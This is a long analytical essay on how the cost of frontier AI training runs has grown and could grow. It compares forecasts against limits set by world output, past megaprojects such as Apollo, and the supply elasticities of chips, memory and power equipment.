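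Developers no longer publish much about their training runs, so there may well have been larger ones since, but we can use company accounts to estimate an upper limit on their size. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Even if all the rest had gone into training one model, that run would have cost less than $6.6 billion. The true figure is probably much lower, since Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on computing for research and development.

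The line was due to cross US GDP in June 2026, during that half-year. A $27 trillion training run would have cost about 26 times the worldwide AI capital spending that Goldman Sachs expects in 2026.

The people paying for the runs also overestimated their cost. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost up to about $1 billion and that the cost would reach $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*. Anthropic had no $10 billion run in 2025, when it spent $4.1 billion on all its training, according to figures that Epoch AI takes from press reports. It didn't have one in the first half of 2026 either, though a $10 billion run in 2027 is still possible.

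Plenty of hardware is available for the next training runs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis data centre held the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. A three-month run on the whole site would take about ten times as many H100-hours as Grok 4 and cost around $5 billion at the same hourly price. But three companies share the site, so a single run is unlikely to use all of it.

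Grok 4's cost of $490 million is close to Epoch AI's adjusted forecast of $380 million for 2025, and about five times what the plain extrapolation from Minerva gives for July 2025. The adjusted growth rate looks less accurate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, which is at least a doubling each year. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, a training run will cost $233 billion in mid-2032, the same year the plain extrapolation gave. The 95 percent range that Cottier and colleagues give for the growth rate, 2.0 to 3.1-fold, puts the date between the end of 2030 and mid-2034.

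### When the growth slowed, and why

Carey's limit of $200 billion would have stopped the trend in 2023 or 2024. But the cost of the largest runs stalled almost as soon as OpenAI had described the trend. According to estimates in Epoch AI's cost study, AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $1.5 million in 2017, and no system cost more for about four years. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Nvidia and Microsoft, then cost $2.1 million, about a hundred-thousandth of Carey's limit.

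AlphaGo Zero was an unusually expensive system for its time, which makes the stall look worse than it was. Still, Lohn and Musser had other signs of a slowdown. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, when the line was at 20,000. Nvidia researchers had estimated that a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days. Lohn and Musser calculated that such a model would have been a year behind the line in October 2021.

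A lack of money can't explain a stall at $2 million, since Google alone was spending thousands of times as much on research. Engineering difficulties probably explain part of it. OpenAI had credited the growth in training compute mainly to researchers learning to use more chips in parallel, along with a willingness to pay for them. By 2021 the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Megatron-Turing NLG ran on 4,480 GPUs, and each copy of the model took up 280. As the number of chips grows, they spend more time waiting for one another's results. Lohn and Musser called this arguably the main obstacle to larger runs.

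Growth resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled about every five months. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gets 3.5-fold a year by multiplying growth in spending (about 2.6-fold a year) by growth in FLOP per dollar (about 1.35-fold). Both rates are far below the 11.5-fold a year of OpenAI's trend.

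Growth in the largest training runs paused again in 2025, though again money had not run out. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to progress in post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run. OpenAI could get a better model by improving post-training than by enlarging the whole run, and market pressure left little time to do both. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more compute again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies were using much of their computing power for experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

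The next limit on growth in training compute may be how long a training run can last. Longer runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027. A developer who trains for too long misses the better methods and chips that arrive in the meantime. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

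### Whether progress slows too

The first replies to OpenAI's trend differed on what its end would mean. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if huge increases in compute had produced the recent progress, each increase had yielded less progress than people thought, and progress would slow when the increases stopped. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from 2019, treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. The post accepts that the trend had to end soon, but says compute might by then have passed the level of a human brain, leaving only the algorithms to improve.

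Lohn and Musser took a middle position. They expected better algorithms and more specialised systems to keep improving AI, but doubted that these would make up for slower growth in compute. They noted that between 2012 and 2018 researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold.

Progress has since sped up. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Reasoning models use more computation when they answer, and developers train them with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. So part of the compute moved out of the main training run,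 while OpenAI's trend and the forecasts that followed it were based only on that run's compute.

The slower growth also brought training compute close to one of Carey's milestones, the amount needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Carey used a middling estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, which gives a total of about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and expected the trend to reach it by early 2022. Grok 4 came within about 12 percent of that total in 2025, at a fortieth of the $20 billion that Carey had assumed a private company could spend.

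### A faster trend today

A developer's total spending on computing is now growing faster than the cost of its largest training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

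If Anthropic's spending grew fourfold a year (0.6 orders of magnitude) from $40 billion, it would pass $233 billion in about fifteen months, near the end of 2027, and the whole of this year's GWP in under six years. This growth must therefore slow by 2032, even if Anthropic could spend an amount equal to all of this year's GWP.

Financing probably won't stop growth in training compute immediately, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which studied Anthropic's plans. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. At fourfold growth, its spending would pass $103 billion in about eight months.

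## What share of output could go to computation, and what would be given up?

The GWP bound assumes that the world could spend everything it produces on computers. Nobody who uses the calculation believes this, and most forecasters assume a small share instead, usually about 1 percent. Using 1 percent lowers the bound a hundredfold, which is more than the sixtyfold spread that comes from the choice of chip, price and speed. But forecasters took the 1 percent mainly from two American megaprojects, and several of the published figures for those projects are wrong.

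### What the world's output consists of

National accounts divide output by its use. Household consumption covers food, rent, clothes, transport and much medical care. Government consumption covers services such as schools, courts and armies. It excludes pensions and benefits, because that money is counted when households spend it. Investment covers things that last, such as houses, roads, factories, machines and software, whoever pays for them. A country's accounts also add exports and subtract imports, but these cancel for the world as a whole.

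Households consume a little over half of GWP, governments consume about a sixth, and about a quarter is invested. Chips and data centres are investment goods. If households and governments kept consuming as much as before, the world could spend at most all of its investment on computers, or about $32 trillion a year. At $2.35 an hour, that would rent 1.6 billion H100s, about 39 times the roughly 40 million in use.

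Investment therefore gives a ceiling of a quarter of GWP, without any guess about how much people are willing to sacrifice. But the world couldn't stay at that ceiling for long, because much of each year's investment replaces things that have worn out. After a few years without repairs to roads, power lines and factories, output would fall.

To spend more than this, households or governments would have to consume less, and some of their consumption involves no payment that could be redirected. For example, GDP includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. A family can give up restaurant meals and spend the savings on computer chips, but it can't redirect rent that it doesn't actually pay.

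### What the last dollar costs

The opportunity cost of a dollar spent on computers is the value of whatever else it would have bought. The first dollars can come from things people would hardly miss, but later ones have to come from food and medicine, so the cost per dollar rises as a larger share is diverted.

Economists often model this by assuming that people value goods logarithmically, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. Suppose the world produces Y dollars of goods and diverts a share s to computation. People have (1 − s)Y left, which they value at ln((1 − s)Y), and losing one more dollar costs them 1/((1 − s)Y). The first dollar cost them only 1/Y. Dividing one by the other gives

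cost of the last dollar ÷ cost of the first = 1/(1 − s)

If the world diverts half its output to computation, the last dollar diverted is twice as great a sacrifice as the first, and if it diverts 99 percent, the last dollar is 100 times as great a sacrifice.

| Share of GWP diverted | Dollars a year | H100s it would rent at $2.35 an hour | Cost of the last dollar, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
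| 1% | $1.28 trillion | 62 million | 1.01 |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | 620 million | 1.11 |
| 25% | $32 trillion | 1.6 billion | 1.33 |
| 50% | $64 trillion | 3.1 billion | 2 |
| 90% | $115 trillion | 5.6 billion | 10 |
| 99% | $127 trillion | 6.2 billion | 100 |

The last part of the diversion is the most painful and adds very little computation. Raising the share of GWP spent on computation from 90 to 99 percent pays for only a tenth more chips, but makes the last dollar ten times as painful to give up. Stopping at half of GWP lowers the ceiling by only a factor of two, which hardly matters for a forecast in orders of magnitude.

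The formula also gives the share of output worth spending on computation. If a dollar of computation is always worth v times as much as the first dollar of other goods given up, people should keep diverting money to computation until 1/(1 − s) equals v, which happens when s = 1 − 1/v. That share is half of output when v is 2, and it stays below 100% for any finite v.

The actual loss of welfare would rise faster than this, because people need a minimum to survive. Suppose that minimum is a fifth of output and welfare grows with the logarithm of consumption above it. When computation takes 50 percent of output, the last dollar diverted then reduces welfare 2.7 times as much as the first, and the loss grows without limit as the share approaches 80 percent.

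At small shares, however, the effect almost disappears. When the world diverts 1 percent of its output, diverting the last dollar sacrifices only 1 percent more value than diverting the first. So the value of other goods can't explain why spending should stop at 1 percent, and forecasters have had to look for other reasons.

### What the United States spent on its largest projects

Most of them looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. The most careful comparison is the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which puts each project at 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year.

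Lohn and Musser give a much higher figure for Apollo, 2.2 percent of GDP a year, which they convert to about $450 billion in 2021 dollars. They cite the same comparison, but in it 2.2 percent is Apollo's share of federal spending in its peak year. At 0.4 percent of GDP, the equivalent is about $80 billion. With that figure, the cost of their projected training run would overtake Apollo's in about February 2024 instead of October 2024.

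Congressional Budget Office figures also show that 2.2 percent is too high for Apollo. Federal spending on all research and development peaked at almost 2 percent of GDP in 1964, and Apollo alone can't have cost more than that.

Carey's figure of about 0.5 percent is much closer. Carey divided $4.5 billion of spending in 1966 by a GDP of $815 billion, which gives 0.55 percent, but the $4.5 billion was NASA's entire budget. Apollo received $3.0 billion of it, or 0.37 percent of GDP, which rounds to the Congressional Research Service's figure of 0.4 percent. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put NASA's spending at 0.8 percent of GDP at the Apollo peak, presumably because they used a broader measure.

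Carey's spending limit of 1 percent comes from dividing the Manhattan Project's three-year cost of $2 billion by GDP for 1945 alone. Spread over the three years, the cost was about 0.3 percent of GDP a year. With a limit of 0.4 percent, Carey's budget would have been $80 billion instead of $200 billion, and the money would have run out about half a year sooner.

A country can spend a larger share of its output than either project took when it feels it has no choice. In 1944, the United States spent 37.8 percent of its GDP on the Second World War, according to Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?*. The same share of GWP today would be $48 trillion, enough to rent 2.3 billion H100s. On the logarithmic formula, giving up the last of those dollars would reduce welfare 1.6 times as much as giving up the first.

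The war is an imperfect guide to how much of its output the world could devote to computation. The American economy was growing very fast, so households gave up far less than 38 percent of their pre-war consumption. The effort also lasted only a few years and was limited to one country's economy. Still, the United States did devote more than a third of its output to the war, so 1 percent could be the maximum only in peacetime.

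### How forecasters arrived at 1 percent

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report known as Bio Anchors that forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The forecast depends partly on how much developers are willing to spend. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

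Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's reasons. Cotra started from a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as high, and Cotra thought they could perhaps borrow up to half their market value. By 2040 a company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build a transformative model. The project might cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, so the run might cost $100 billion. Cotra based the 1 percent cap for later years on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Once spending reached the cap, it would grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year.

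Both projects actually peaked at 0.4 percent of US GDP, so the 1 percent cap is two and a half times as high as either precedent. A cost of $1 billion that doubles every two years wouldn't reach that cap until the early 2040s.

One reader of the draft asked why Cotra had used a country's GDP instead of GWP. The reader argued that large technology companies sell all over the world, so their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. GWP is about four times US GDP, so the change would allow two more doublings, or four more years of growth at Cotra's rate. Cotra replied that she had considered GWP, but that using it made her want to lower the percentage, because people coordinate less well globally than at the scale of a nation. She kept GDP because it offered more precedents for comparison.

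Three years later, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy did use world output in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which modelled how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. Davidson split the cost of the largest training run into how much the world spends on computation for AI and what fraction of that computation goes into that run.

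The two parts grow at different speeds. Davidson expected world spending to double about every three years, a guess based on the chip industry's growth, the time needed to build a chip factory and the expansion of weapons production in wartime. The fraction could grow faster, because developers only have to move existing chips from other work to the largest run. In Davidson's model, it triples each year once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's value, which happens when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. In 2023 there was room for the fraction to grow by three or four orders of magnitude, but Davidson expected only one or two to remain by 2030.

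After that, the cost of the largest run keeps doubling every three years until it reaches about 1 percent of GWP. Davidson sets the same 1 percent limit on global spending on hardware research. At this year's GWP, 1 percent is $1.28 trillion, more than six times the roughly $200 billion at which Cotra's forecast slows to 3 percent growth. In most of Davidson's simulations, though, AI can do all cognitive work before any training run costs that much, so the cap rarely affects the result.

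Professional forecasters expected far less spending than either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of the superforecasters answered the question on training costs. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected the cost to double only every 8.4 years after that. At that pace, it would be about $300 million in 2050.

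According to Hadshar, many of the forecasters started from the cost of recent training runs and multiplied it by a modest factor. They noted that the cost had stayed near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. One team cited an AI Impacts post, presumably Carey's, to argue that fast growth couldn't last much longer. But Carey's limit for a private company was $20 billion, nearly 600 times the forecast of $35 million for 2024, so it gave no reason to expect costs to stay near that forecast.

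When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, the model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending accounted for more of the change than any other input.

### How the spending forecasts have held up

According to Epoch AI's estimates, by 2023 a training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Grok 4, at an estimated $490 million in July 2025, cost more than their forecast for 2050.

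Cotra did much better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective that uses John Crox's comparison, both Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on willingness to spend and the price of computation. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. They assumed about 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 200 percent, according to the comparison.

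That verdict is fair for spending in 2025, when Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. The forecast was less accurate for earlier years. Cotra thought it quite likely that somebody would complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but the record among published systems that year was about $2 million. Developers may have had more expensive models that they never released, as Cotra expected, but it is unlikely that any cost forty times as much. Costs then grew fast enough to make up most of the difference.

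Cotra's growth rate has since looked too low. Doubling every two years is growth of 1.4-fold a year, well below the 2.4-fold Cottier and colleagues measured. At their rate, a run would cost 1 percent of US GDP roughly ten years earlier than on Cotra's path. The cap has not been tested yet. US GDP is about $32 trillion, so 1 percent is $320 billion, and Grok 4 cost about a 650th of that.

### Whether profit should set the share

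A more basic objection to a 1 percent cap based on what Apollo cost is that companies invest as much as they expect to earn back. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had no revenue, and the Congressional Research Service warned against using them as models for energy research partly for this reason. The government was the only customer for a bomb or a Moon landing, whereas new energy technology and most AI have to sell in a market.

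Cotra accepted much of this in the exchange about GWP. She wrote that a better method would estimate how much value a transformative model would create, how much of that value the developer would keep, and how large the developer would be by then, and would use these estimates to work out what a rational company would invest.

Davidson estimates that AI that readily automated a fifth of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year, because about half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to labour. If one developer kept a tenth of that gain, or $1 trillion a year, for five years, the earnings would be worth about $3.8 trillion today to an investor who requires a 10 percent return. That is 12 percent of US GDP. If competition left the developer with only a hundredth of the gain, the earnings would be worth $380 billion, or 1.2 percent of US GDP.

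On these assumptions, a 1 percent cap implies that developers will keep only about a hundredth of the value they create. A cap that low is defensible, since rival companies already sell similar models and investors would also have to allow for the chance that the project fails. But the result changes tenfold depending on the share developers keep, which nobody knows, so it helps to look at precedent as well.

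The reader who had asked about GWP thought that spending might exceed the profitable amount, because rich founders could pay for AI with money they had meant for charity or exploration. Cotra expected spending to fall short of that amount, because a transformative model might be so profitable that no company could raise as much money as it would be rational to spend.

Railways are a better precedent for this kind of investment than Apollo, because private investors funded much of their construction in the hope of profit. Tunguz puts US railway spending at 6.0 percent of GDP at its peak in 1870, and telecoms spending at 1.2 percent in the boom of 2000. These are rough figures from an investor's blog, and the same table puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent, apparently by dividing its whole cost by one year's GDP, as Carey did. Even if railway spending was only half of Tunguz's figure,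 it was still three times the cap.

### AI spending in 2026

Total AI investment already takes a larger share of US GDP than Apollo or the Manhattan Project did at its peak. According to Understanding AI, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle had capital spending of $241 billion in 2024, or 0.82 percent of US GDP. In the second quarter of 2025 they spent $97 billion, or 1.28 percent of that quarter's GDP. Not all of this was for AI, but the second-quarter share was about three times the peak share of either project.

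The sums are much smaller as a share of world output. Based on GWP figures from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the five companies' spending was 0.22 percent of GWP in 2024 and was running at about 0.33 percent in mid-2025. Goldman Sachs estimates worldwide AI capital spending in 2026 at $1.02 trillion, which is 0.8 percent of GWP and about 3 percent of world investment. It also equals about 3 percent of US GDP, although part of the money comes from companies outside the US.

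The total depends heavily on what counts as AI spending. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* mentions a forecast of $2.5 trillion for 2026, nearly 2 percent of GWP. That forecast must use a much wider definition than Goldman's.

None of this exceeds Cotra's cap, which applies to a single training run. Worldwide AI investment is about 2,000 times the estimated cost of Grok 4, because only a small part of the money goes into any one run. A government could close part of this gap by pooling chips. Berg and Ho calculated that combining American companies' computing resources under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much computation, even with no extra money.

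They also estimated that an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, if chip prices kept falling as before. That is about 240 times the computation used to train Grok 4. They noted that American companies were already on course to spend close to that budget on Nvidia's AI hardware. Matching Apollo in 2025 would therefore hardly have raised spending above the private trend.

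Whether the share keeps rising depends on lenders and shareholders as well as on the companies, and it could fall quickly if they came to expect less profit. In October the IMF listed the debt behind the AI boom among the growing risks to the world economy, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and its forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. If AI disappointed investors, companies could cut their investment sharply, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*. In one IMF scenario it describes, American shares fall 20 percent and global growth falls by 1.1 percent relative to the main forecast by 2028.

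So far there is little sign that AI spending has reduced total investment in other areas. The IMF credits it with helping to keep world growth above 3 percent in 2026 despite an energy shock, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. In the United States, large equipment imports offset the boost. Because a country can import computers, its spending on them as a share of GDP doesn't show how much of its own output it has diverted. Much of the diverted output is in countries such as Taiwan, whose economy the IMF expects to grow 10.7 percent this year. The world as a whole can't import computers, so spending as a share of GWP measures the diversion directly.

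The pressure shows up in particular markets. 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same forecast, cites the IMF as saying that AI spending has raised demand for capital goods, construction services, land, energy and skilled labour, and has added to inflation before bringing any broad gain in productivity. Other builders and manufacturers need the same things and presumably pay more for them or wait longer, but the IMF's list doesn't measure how much investment they have given up. The logarithmic formula would predict almost no strain from diverting 0.8 percent of world output, but it treats output as a single pool of money, and money diverted from restaurants can't be turned into more electricians or transformers within a year.

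## What would happen to the price if the world tried to buy that much?

The GWP bound prices six billion H100s at the rate the world pays to rent about 40 million. But filling an order that large would require increasingly expensive sites, materials, power plants and workers, so each extra dollar would buy less computation than the one before.

If the price rises with quantity, the world would get less computation than the formula gives, so the bound still holds but is looser. The bound fails only if a huge order makes computation cheaper, which could also happen but would take longer.

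### How much less the money would buy

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. Suppose it has a constant value e. The quantity Q then depends on the price P as Q = A × P^e, where A is a constant, and total spending is P × Q = A × P^(1+e). If spending rises by a factor k, the price rises by k^(1/(1+e)) and the quantity rises by

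k^(e/(1+e))

With an elasticity of 1, for example, spending 100 times as much buys ten times the quantity at ten times the price. The GWP bound assumes an infinite elasticity, so the price never changes.

The table shows what happens if spending on computation rises 200-fold, from half a percent of world output to all of it. The elasticities are illustrative. The last column divides the working bound of 10^32 FLOP a year by the rise in price.

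| Elasticity | Rise in quantity | Rise in price | Bound after the price rise, FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4-fold | 59-fold | 1.7 × 10^30 |
| 0.5 | 6-fold | 34-fold | 2.9 × 10^30 |
| 1 | 14-fold | 14-fold | 7 × 10^30 |
| 3 | 53-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.7 × 10^31 |
| 5 | 83-fold | 2.4-fold | 4.1 × 10^31 |
| 10 | 124-fold | 1.6-fold | 6.2 × 10^31 |

AI capital spending is about 0.8 percent of GWP this year, so the factor by which it would grow to reach all of GWP is closer to 125 than 200. This changes the results little, with the quantity of computation rising 5-fold, 11-fold and 37-fold at supply elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 3.

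Rising prices, on top of the sacrifice of other goods, make the last part of the money even less useful. At an elasticity of 1, spending a tenth of GWP would buy 4.5 times as much computation as spending half a percent, but spending all of GWP would buy only about three times as much as spending a tenth.

### What economists have measured

No one seems to have published a supply elasticity for AI chips. Economists have estimated several for machinery in general, because the elasticity determines who gains from tax breaks for investment. If supply is inelastic, a tax break mostly lets machine makers charge more.

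Goolsbee's "Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods" (1997) estimated the short-run supply elasticity of capital goods at around 1. A 10 percent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, and the effect lasted several years. Prices rose most for goods with long order backlogs and little competition from imports. AI chips also have long backlogs, and imports can't relieve a worldwide increase in demand.

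Later work mostly found higher elasticities. *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) argues that tax incentives coincided with changes in machine makers' costs, and finds no effect on prices after controlling for those costs. House and Shapiro, in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, studied American tax breaks of 2002 and 2003 and estimated an elasticity between 6 and 14.

Edgerton (2011), in *Estimating Machinery Supply Elasticities Using Output Price Booms*, studied changes in demand unrelated to taxes. When the prices of houses, crops and oil soared in the 2000s, builders, farmers and oil companies wanted more machines. Relative to earlier trends, the quantity of construction machinery rose 44 percent while its price rose about 5 percent. Farm machinery rose 40 percent in quantity and 8 percent in price, and mining machinery rose 75 percent in quantity and 15 percent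 in price. Edgerton estimates supply elasticities of at least 10 for construction machinery, about 3 for farm machinery and about 5 for mining machinery.

These results favour the lower rows of the table, but I would not extrapolate far from them. None of the booms doubled the quantity, while a 200-fold rise in spending at an elasticity of 5 requires an 83-fold increase in quantity. The booms also began just after a recession, when factories had spare capacity, and American buyers could import machines from abroad. A world putting everything into computers would have no spare capacity and nowhere else to import from.

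The supply of memory chips, which are more relevant to computation, looks much less elastic. According to Design & Reuse's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?*, the price of a gigabit of DRAM, the working memory in most computers, rose 47 percent in the year to January 2018. The volume sold was growing by only about 13 percent a year. That implies a supply elasticity of roughly 0.3. The true figure is probably lower, because memory makers tend to increase output every year regardless of price.

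### What AI demand did to memory prices

The current boom has had a much larger effect on memory. AI chips use a stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the servers around them use ordinary DRAM. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Samsung's average selling price, which includes HBM, rose about 40 percent, while its shipments grew by a few percent at most. Micron charged about 17 percent more and shipped 4 percent less. The elasticity over that single quarter was therefore close to zero.

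TrendForce expected prices to rise another 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Contract prices then rose about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, a Chinese technology news report. The rise is slowing, and 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, a Taiwanese report, gives a forecast of 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter. Long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and PC and phone makers can't afford to pay much more.

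DRAM makers' revenue rose 4.7-fold, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Sims reports in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* that memory makers have quintupled their prices since last year. If that is roughly right, almost all of the extra revenue came from higher prices, and buyers got little more memory. The increase in revenue is about $600 billion at an annual rate. Not all of it comes from AI companies, since buyers of phones and PCs pay the higher prices too.

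### Rents, packaging and turbines

Rents for AI chips have risen less than memory prices. An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on data from the price tracker Silicon Data. By mid-October the rent was $2.74 in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, all of GWP would cover the rent on 5.3 billion H100s, down from 6.2 billion at the spring price.

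Estimates of how much rents have risen for newer chips differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from Ornn, another price tracker, showing that rents since January are up 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143, 111 and 54 percent, also from Ornn's data. The latter figures may compare rents with what steady depreciation would predict, since Asianet Newsable gives a range of 9 to 143 percent for that comparison. Silicon Data shows a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August.

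Quoted rents can also understate a shortage, because a buyer may not be able to get a chip at the quoted price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market in early 2026 with high prices and almost nothing available. Some cloud companies have since raised their list prices. Nebius raised its prices by between 17 and 21 percent on October 1, to $4.50 an hour for the H100 and $9.50 for the newer B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

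Rents rose even though the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the 35 percent rise in the H100's rent had caused all of that growth, the elasticity of supply would be about 3. But companies had designed the better chips and ordered much of the new capacity before rents went up, so the true elasticity must be smaller.

Further up the supply chain, price increases have been modest so far. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips, also packages them with their memory using a process called CoWoS. It may raise the price of this packaging by up to 20 percent, according to an unconfirmed report in Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Industry estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027. If both happened, the implied elasticity would be about 4.

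TSMC's planned prices for making the chips themselves seem to rise with the quantity ordered, as on a supply curve. Sims reports base increases of 5 to 10 percent from the start of 2027, and possibly another 10 to 15 percent on orders beyond a customer's original forecast. TSMC could probably charge more. The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* reports that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that he would like to raise prices but would avoid the abrupt increases some memory makers had imposed. So some customers wait instead of paying more, and the price doesn't show how scarce the capacity is.

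Power equipment has become more expensive as well. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose from 58 gigawatts in 2024 to 100 gigawatts in 2025, and average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to an industry researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Utility Dive reports that the head of GE Vernova, a large turbine maker, accepted $2,500 per kilowatt as a fair estimate of the market price for American orders. The company expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. Data centres are only one source of this demand, accounting for about a fifth of GE Vernova's gas-equipment customers.

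### Which of these prices matter most

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the full paper behind the 2.4-fold growth rate, breaks down the hardware and energy cost of large training runs. On average, AI chips made up 44 percent of the cost, the rest of the server 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent. Doubling the price of chips would therefore make a training run cost 44 percent more, while doubling the price of energy would add only 9 percent. The breakdown is approximate and leaves out the data centre building.

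For four models, research staff accounted for an estimated 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost, including experiments and pay, while energy accounted for only 2 to 6 percent. Researchers' pay is not part of the price of a FLOP, so it doesn't affect the bound, but a developer pays it from the same budget as computation.

The turbine boom has raised prices sharply but adds little to the cost of computation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts on average, including cooling and supporting equipment. An extra $1,000 per kilowatt therefore adds $1,400 per chip, about 4 percent of the $35,000 that an H100 server costs per GPU, and the turbine will outlast several generations of chips.

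These shares describe purchases at today's scale. A cheap input can become the expensive one if its supply is hard to expand. If an input makes up a tenth of a system's cost and has a supply elasticity of 0.5, buying ten times as much of it would raise its price 100-fold. Each system would then cost about 11 times as much, even if the other inputs' prices stayed the same.

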